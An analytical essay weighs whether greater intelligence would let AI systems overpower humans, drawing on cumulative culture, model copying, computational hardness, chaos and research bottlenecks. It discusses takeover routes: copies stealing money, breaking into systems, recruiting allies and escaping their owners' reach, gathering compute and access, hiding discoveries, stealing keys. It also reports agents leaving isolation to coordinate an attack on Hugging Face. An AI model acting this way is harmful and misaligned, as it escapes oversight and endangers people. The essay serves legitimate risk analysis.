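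The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks humans' main advantage is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation adds to until nobody could invent all of it alone. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes the Inuit of north-western Greenland, who lost many of their most knowledgeable people in an epidemic in the 1820s. Although their brains had not changed, the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and their community went without both for decades until other Inuit arrived and taught them again.

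Henrich also gives an imaginary example. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing something useful in a lifetime but has only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention manages to learn it half the time. If a share *q* of the Geniuses have the invention, then in the long run

*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *q*

which gives about 18%. The same reasoning gives 99.9% for the Butterflies, almost none of whom worked it out for themselves. A group of poor inventors who learn from many others can therefore end up far ahead of a group of brilliant loners.

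Grace argues that if human power comes from shared knowledge, an AI that surpasses one human hasn't surpassed what gave humans control. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from other continents. The Manhattan Project had John von Neumann and still took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society can.

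The opposing view is that individual brains made culture possible. Chimpanzees have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but their knowledge hardly accumulates, and chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to talk. Human brains are about three times as large, and something about them must explain why only humans built radios. Henrich doesn't deny this, since he argues that brains and culture shaped each other's evolution.

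Much of the disagreement is about what to call intelligence. Copying a skill accurately is itself a mental ability, and Herrmann and colleagues included it in their tests. If intelligence includes learning from others, humans probably do control other animals because they are more intelligent, but that explanation is doubtful if intelligence means solving new problems alone. Many AI benchmarks test how well a model solves problems alone, so they may not measure the ability that gave humans their advantage.

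### AI systems that copy what they learn

The cultural explanation may make AI more worrying, because AI systems could be much better than humans at accumulating knowledge. Grace herself guesses that they will easily beat people at learning from humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with each other. Unlike the Stone Age genius, language models start with an enormous amount of human writing.

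People pass on skills slowly, through talk, books and practice, and lose something each time. Developers can copy a trained model along with its memory, so every copy starts with everything the original has learned. In Henrich's example, this would be like raising the chance of learning from a friend from 50% to 100%. The equation for the Geniuses becomes *q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *q*, so all of them eventually have the invention, even with only one friend each. *From AGI to ASI* calls it plausible that cultural evolution among superintelligent systems would eventually be much faster than among humans, who have to compress what they know into words.

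The number of copies could also grow very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these would multiply the number of copies developers can run by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of today's models for each one they can run now, more than the number of people alive. The paper stresses that the trend may not last and that more advanced models may need much more computing power each.

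Copies have limits as well. An AI that studies another copy's records can't always tell which results that copy caused and which would have happened anyway. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the advisers are copies that all fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Developers could give copies different training or information, but then the copies would no longer be identical.

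Acting as a group also requires coordination. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation in July 2026 exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission, but not that more intelligent agents gain more power.

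### Whether numbers alone could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't need superior intelligence to defeat humanity. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. If the copies all wanted to disempower humanity, he thinks they could do so by ordinary means, such as making or stealing money, breaking into computer systems, recruiting human allies and setting up their own computers where people couldn't easily shut them down.

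This version of the argument requires only a very large number of AIs, each about as capable as a human. It may still fit the rule that intelligence brings power, depending on what we count as the agent. Each copy is only as intelligent as a person, but *From AGI to ASI* allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. A reader of Patel's essay replied with a similar point. People have to divide planning, technical knowledge and social skill among themselves, and power tends to go to whoever directs the others. One AI could combine all three and run thousands of copies that pursue the same goal.

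Karnofsky's argument depends on his assumption that the copies share a goal. Grace asks what proportion of AI work would be directed towards the systems' own goals. A hundred million copies answering customers' emails are not working together to overpower people. The copies would also start out on computers whose owners could stop most of them at once, which no government could do to a hundred million people. Karnofsky would reply that a hostile group would first get beyond its owners' reach. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the copies could do that before anyone noticed, and at that stage their total number matters less than the access that a few of them have.

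Humans largely decide how much access AI gets. In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace points out that how much people benefit from society's knowledge depends on whether they have a job, property, legal rights and other people's trust. AI systems may have none of these, and their owners would collect the money they earned. Employers also have reason to avoid a worker whose aims they can't check, even if the worker is very good.

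That reluctance has proved limited. *From AGI to ASI* cites AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Companies clearly will give AI more access if the work is valuable enough, though these results don't show that anyone has given it control over important decisions. The ability to find security flaws could also help a system get access that nobody gave it.

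Grace also compares AI with corporations. A large company pursues goals, can do far more than any individual and has interests that differ from the public's, yet companies haven't taken over the world. If the argument for AI domination applies equally to companies, it leads to a false conclusion. The natural reply is that companies are made of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. Grace accepts that this might be the relevant difference, but says it then has to be part of the argument. The comparison is least reassuring for the automated firms Patel thinks most likely, because they would have few or no such employees.

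### Tools and the forecasting prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. They understand power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically very similar to people who lived before agriculture, but knowledge and technology have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. AI likewise gives power to the people who use it, and they see the relevant question as how to keep control of that power. A human with today's tools is a much stronger opponent than the unaided human in most benchmark comparisons.

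This is a good reason to compare AI with people who use AI. It is a less convincing reason to set intelligence aside, because AI, unlike earlier tools, can do some of the planning. A bulldozer gives its driver more power to clear a forest, but it can't decide which forest to clear. As people hand more of those decisions to AI, it becomes less clear that the power it provides still belongs to them.

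Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think chance limits what anyone can foresee, and that skilled humans are already close to the limit. An AI that can't predict how governments and voters will react has less of an advantage in any plan to gain power over them.

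In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

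If that trend held through 2026, the best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters. That would weaken the case that trained people have a lasting lead, but it wouldn't falsify the prediction, which is only that AI won't do meaningfully better. ForecastBench also includes questions about economic and weather data, and its human forecasts don't come from teams equipped with AI. *AI is not normal technology* claims that the prediction has failed or soon will, but that would require AI to clearly outperform AI-equipped human teams on political questions.

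An AI that was no more accurate than the best human forecasters could still gain an advantage by making good forecasts where people currently make none. A superforecaster may spend hours on one question, while copies of a model could forecast how every minister, company and rival would react to each of a thousand possible plans.

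## Limits on what greater intelligence can achieve

Copies of a model could forecast the results of a thousand plans, but some events may be unpredictable at any level of intelligence. Critics of the domination claim also argue that some problems take too long to compute, that experiments and institutions move slowly, and that it will get harder and harder for AI systems to improve themselves.

Any of these could limit how well an AI performs without limiting its lead over people. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can force a draw against any AI. Chess also has a limit, perfect play, but the best human players are so far below it that programs beat them easily. A limit prevents a large AI lead only if people are already close to it, or if each further step towards it takes far more resources than the last.

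### Problems that take too long to solve

Adams objects to "intelligence" as a technical term and thinks computer science offers a better one, "hardness". A hard problem is one that no program is likely to solve efficiently, however clever its designer.

Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip through a list of places. With 20 places there are about 61 million billion possible trips, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about two years. With 25 places it would need nearly ten million years. Better methods avoid checking every trip, but nobody has found one that stays fast for every list as the lists get longer. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

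The courier's problem is NP-hard. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, if the question is whether a round trip of under 500 kilometres exists, the evidence is a route, and checking it only takes adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Adams concedes that nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but says that all serious people who study the question believe it is. He suggests using hard problems as obstacles around AI, as cryptography uses them to protect messages. He also expects AI systems to run into plenty of hard problems even if nobody builds such obstacles.

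The main weakness of this argument is that hardness concerns worst cases and exact answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter trip existed, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. But by June 2003 they knew that a better route could save at most 69 units out of 855,597, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent and too little for a courier to wait a year for. *From AGI to ASI* likewise notes that approximate solutions often do far better in practice than the worst-case bounds suggest.

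Hard problems limit people too, as Adams says, so we can't tell from hardness alone whether AI or people will be ahead. But hardness can mean that even a small lead takes much more computing power. If a method's running time doubles with each extra place, an AI with a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more places than people who use the same method. In the Swedish case, an AI's lead could never have been more than 69 units, because people had already found an answer within 69 units of the best possible one.

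Encryption best supports Adams's argument because messages are hard to read only for those without the key. A bank with the key can read its messages immediately, while an AI without it can't. But the AI might steal the key or persuade an employee to hand it over, and Adams doesn't claim to know how to turn cryptography into a general method of AI safety.

AI may also change what people believe is hard. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the problem in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*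 explains that the running time of OpenAI's method grows more slowly than that, but still too quickly to count as fast, so the larger question about NP remains open.

Both companies used Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, but in early December Eurasia Review still described the results as claims. Two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. One of them, Russell Impagliazzo, expects immediate consequences for almost no one outside the field, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* adds that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption.

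If the proofs hold, hundreds of studies have relied on a limit that applied only to the methods people knew. An AI that found a much faster method and kept it secret could have a lead that specialists had thought impossible. But AI systems are also finding new limits. In November, OpenAI claimed that the time needed to multiply large square matrices grows at least as fast as the 2.25th power of their size, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported. If that is right, no AI can find a method whose running time grows more slowly, at least within the standard model of arithmetic that the proof assumes.

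### Forecasting and steering

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. The forecast then lasts for

range in days = 2 × log₂(largest useful error / initial error)

A thousandfold better measurement adds about 20 days, because it allows about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A millionfold better measurement adds about 40 days, because range grows with the logarithm of precision.

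In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calculates how quickly a pinball's path becomes unpredictable. The ball bounces between round discs, and uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as a disc. Nobody can measure or launch the ball to within less than an atom's width, so even a player who knew the laws of motion perfectly couldn't plan a longer series of bounces. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about three bodies moving under each other's gravity. He expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict such systems only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today.

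Unlike hardness, chaos limits an AI's lead quite directly. In a weather-like system where errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times better extend the AI's forecast by only about 20 days, whether people can forecast 5 days ahead or 50. Those extra days might still be enough to make a fortune or win a battle. Nobody knows a doubling time for errors about elections or wars, so this calculation is only a rough guide to politics.

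In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply this reasoning to the domination claim. They think events over several years are so unpredictable that, beyond some level, better planning brings little advantage. They also distinguish AI systems that pursue long-term goals from AI tools for short tasks, such as writing a program or proving a theorem. Because people can use these tools, an AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who already had superhuman help with short tasks. Its advantage over them would be in long-term planning, where Barak and Edelman expect the gain to be small.

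Their opponents can reply that an agent doesn't have to forecast a system it can steer. A good pinball player watches the ball and hits it when it comes within reach, without predicting 30 bounces. In the earlier example, someone who measured the system every two days and corrected its course would only have to deal with one doubling of the error at a time. Chaos can even help, because a small push has large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA used only a little leftover fuel to send an old spacecraft towards a comet, by nudging it where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon would magnify the change.

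An AI seeking control might therefore not need a detailed ten-year plan. It could gather money, computing power and access to other people's systems, which would be useful in almost any future, and decide what to do as events unfolded.

But an AI can steer events only if it has the access needed to influence them. It must also act repeatedly, which gives people more chances to notice. Barak and Edelman could add that reacting quickly is a short task, so people could use AI tools for that too. This would work only if the tools served those people's interests and had enough authority to act without waiting for a committee. Their argument is strongest against an AI that depends on a secret plan made years in advance, and weaker against one that can respond in seconds when its opponents meet once a week.

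### Waiting, data and other people

Amodei borrows a concept from economics and proposes that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more they would get from extra intelligence if everything else stayed the same. Extra intelligence may not help if something else is lacking, just as another pilot doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, and laws and customs among the things that may hold back a very intelligent AI.

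A drug project might take a human team ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent growing cells, treating animals and following patients. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster, but can't speed up the other work, would finish in six years and about two weeks. That is nearly four years sooner than the human team, but even infinitely fast thinking would save only those two extra weeks.

Amodei also gives the best reply, which is that intelligence can reduce the waiting. A better researcher chooses more informative experiments or finds a way to learn from cells what used to require live animals. If the AI in the example needed only a third as many experiments, the six years would become two. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on part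 of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Some things can't be hurried. *From AGI to ASI* lists six fundamental limits on a superintelligence. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of how each would affect the superintelligence's lead over humans.

| Limit | Example | Effect on the lead over humans |
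|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light | Very little, since the fastest human nerve signals are roughly 2.5 million times slower than light |
| Real time | An organism grows at its own pace | Caps the lead in speed wherever a simulation can't replace the experiment |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Favours whoever already owns the factories, which at first means people |
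| Ignorance | Measurements are incomplete and imprecise | Keeps the lead small if both sides have the same poor data, but not if the AI has better sensors |
| Complexity | Finding the shortest round trip | Binds both sides, though one may have better approximations |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Binds both sides and rarely decides a practical contest |

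According to the paper, it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing. The limits are also much too loose to show that an AI couldn't overpower people, because doing so requires nothing close to the speed of light.

Laws and customs are a different kind of limit, because an AI might choose to break them. Amodei's AI respects them because he is describing a future in which AI has good aims, and he says that an AI without such aims brings back the question of risk. Rules on clinical trials would slow an honest AI doing drug research but might not slow one that was willing to test a drug illegally. But the second AI would have to deal with the people who enforce the rules, and they control money, buildings and police forces. Institutions may therefore protect people more by opposing such an AI than by delaying it.

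Amodei describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. That should count as superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, though some of Amodei's critics conclude from his emphasis on bottlenecks that he doesn't believe in it. Amodei repeats the description in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to specify the level of AI that raises civilizational concerns for him.

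The critics imagine a stronger system, so far beyond human geniuses that it would quickly find ways around apparent bottlenecks. They point out that people differ greatly in ability even though every human brain runs on about 20 watts, so returns to intelligence could start to diminish only far above the human range. His defenders reply that he accepts such intelligence is possible but expects the world to respond to it more slowly than the critics do. Differences among people are good evidence that greater intelligence is possible, but they don't show how many experiments it would make unnecessary. Neither side has much evidence on that question for systems far beyond human ability.

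A lack of data could limit an AI's lead in another way. *From AGI to ASI* describes co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. The paper considers it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, a single AI's understanding would stay near the human level, and its advantage would come from speed and memory. But the paper says that large groups of such systems could go far beyond one human, and that learning through experiments might remove the barrier.

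Mathematics provides a partial test, because it doesn't require a laboratory. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organisation that develops Lean said on 21 November that it had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work towards the right setting and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The result makes it harder to believe that models can only repeat what people know, but it doesn't test whether a model could discover a concept like force from raw observations.

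Progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in medicine or manufacturing because mathematical results can be checked much faster. A mathematician can confirm within a day whether a long proof works, while a doctor may need years to learn whether a drug does. Breaking into computers is more like mathematics, since an attacker often learns immediately whether an attempt has succeeded. An AI's lead might therefore grow much faster in hacking than in building factories.

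### Whether self-improvement slows down

Good expected machines to design better machines until human intelligence was far behind. François Chollet, who defines intelligence in terms of learning efficiency, rejected this in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Like Henrich, he credited human achievements more to civilisation than to individual brains. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries provide tools for making further discoveries. People have put exponentially more effort into science, yet in his view progress has been roughly linear. He expected self-improving AI to face the same diminishing returns.

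One objection is that scientists improved their instruments, libraries and methods but not their brains, while an AI might improve the researcher as well. Chollet could answer that removing one bottleneck exposes another, such as the time experiments take.

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find and physical resources run out. He also cites evidence that computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. The chess example depends on the scale used, however, because linear growth in Elo rating is exponential growth in the expected odds of winning.

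Good evidence supports his point about ideas. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But harder research doesn't necessarily stop a feedback loop. Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's research, and doubling their efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips.

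- If each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, the first takes one year, the next two years and the one after that four years.
- If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the first takes 12 months, the next 9 months and the one after that just under 7. The whole endless series would fit into four years, though some other limit would stop it sooner.

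The loop speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Between the early 1970s and 2014, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while research rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 15% more research than the last, well below twofold. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can be consistent with an explosion. But chips don't design their own successors, and the figure for AI software may be quite different.

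The example also assumes that research needs only researchers. AI companies test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. With only enough of it for ten experiments, a thousand AI researchers may achieve little more than a hundred would. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Using one model, they estimated that labour can replace computing power, which makes an explosion more likely. Using a second model that accounts for how large the most advanced experiments have become, they estimated that companies need both together, which would limit the loop. The data don't yet show which model is right.

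*From AGI to ASI* is more optimistic about research labour. It estimates that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by diverting computers from other work, whereas training that many people takes years. The paper considers it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. That seems right, but a more than negligible effect could still be much too small to keep progress accelerating.

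The loop also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. After the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Parts of AI research can be tested this way, since a company can measure how quickly a model trains or how many programs it gets right. But finding out whether a new model can run a business for a year may take a year. *From AGI to ASI* warns that self-improvement could stall or go wrong if evaluation doesn't keep up. Self-improvement might therefore raise some abilities much faster than others.

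In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport calls the appeal to self-improvement a sleight of hand because it replaces an explanation of how anyone would build a superintelligence. He compares it to planning fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone knows how to clone one. Part of his evidence was that coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. That evidence is out of date, since AI has now translated a 500,000-line program, but his demand for an account of the later steps still stands. A reader replied that superintelligence may not need self-improvement, because developers who discovered the brain's algorithms could run them on chips, speed them up and make copies.

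Diminishing returns would slow the improvement of AI systems but wouldn't necessarily limit their lead over humans. People's brains aren't getting better each year, so an AI that improved by a little less each year would still pull further ahead. Slower improvement would mainly give people more time to notice problems and respond. It would also make it more likely that several companies have systems of similar ability.

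### Finding out where returns flatten

Developers could look for flattening by giving several models of different general ability the same job, data, money and time. If results improve from the weakest model to the middle one but no further, extra intelligence may have little to add. But scores also stop rising when a test is too easy, so the job needs a measure that can keep rising, such as profit or the number of drugs that work. A proven limit, like the one in the Swedish example, is even better because it shows how much improvement is left.

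Researchers could also vary inputs other than intelligence. Suppose a laboratory's AI finds 10 useful compounds. A more capable model finds 11, while the old model with twice as many tests finds 19. The laboratory is short of tests, and a more intelligent AI would add little until it found a way to need fewer of them.

Historical records can also help show whether returns to intelligence flatten. Amodei expects high returns in biology partly because the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, and because many discoveries came years after they had become possible. He adds that successful projects often had little money. If returns had flattened, we would expect discoveries to be spread randomly among researchers, to come soon after somebody invented the necessary instrument, and to go mostly to the projects with the largest budgets.

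For a contest with people, researchers would also have to let the AI act instead of only answering questions. Increasingly capable models might all forecast a negotiation with the same accuracy, which would suggest that chance limits what anyone can foresee. If the more capable models still got better deals when they took part, greater capability would still be helping them influence the outcome, even though it no longer improved their forecasts.
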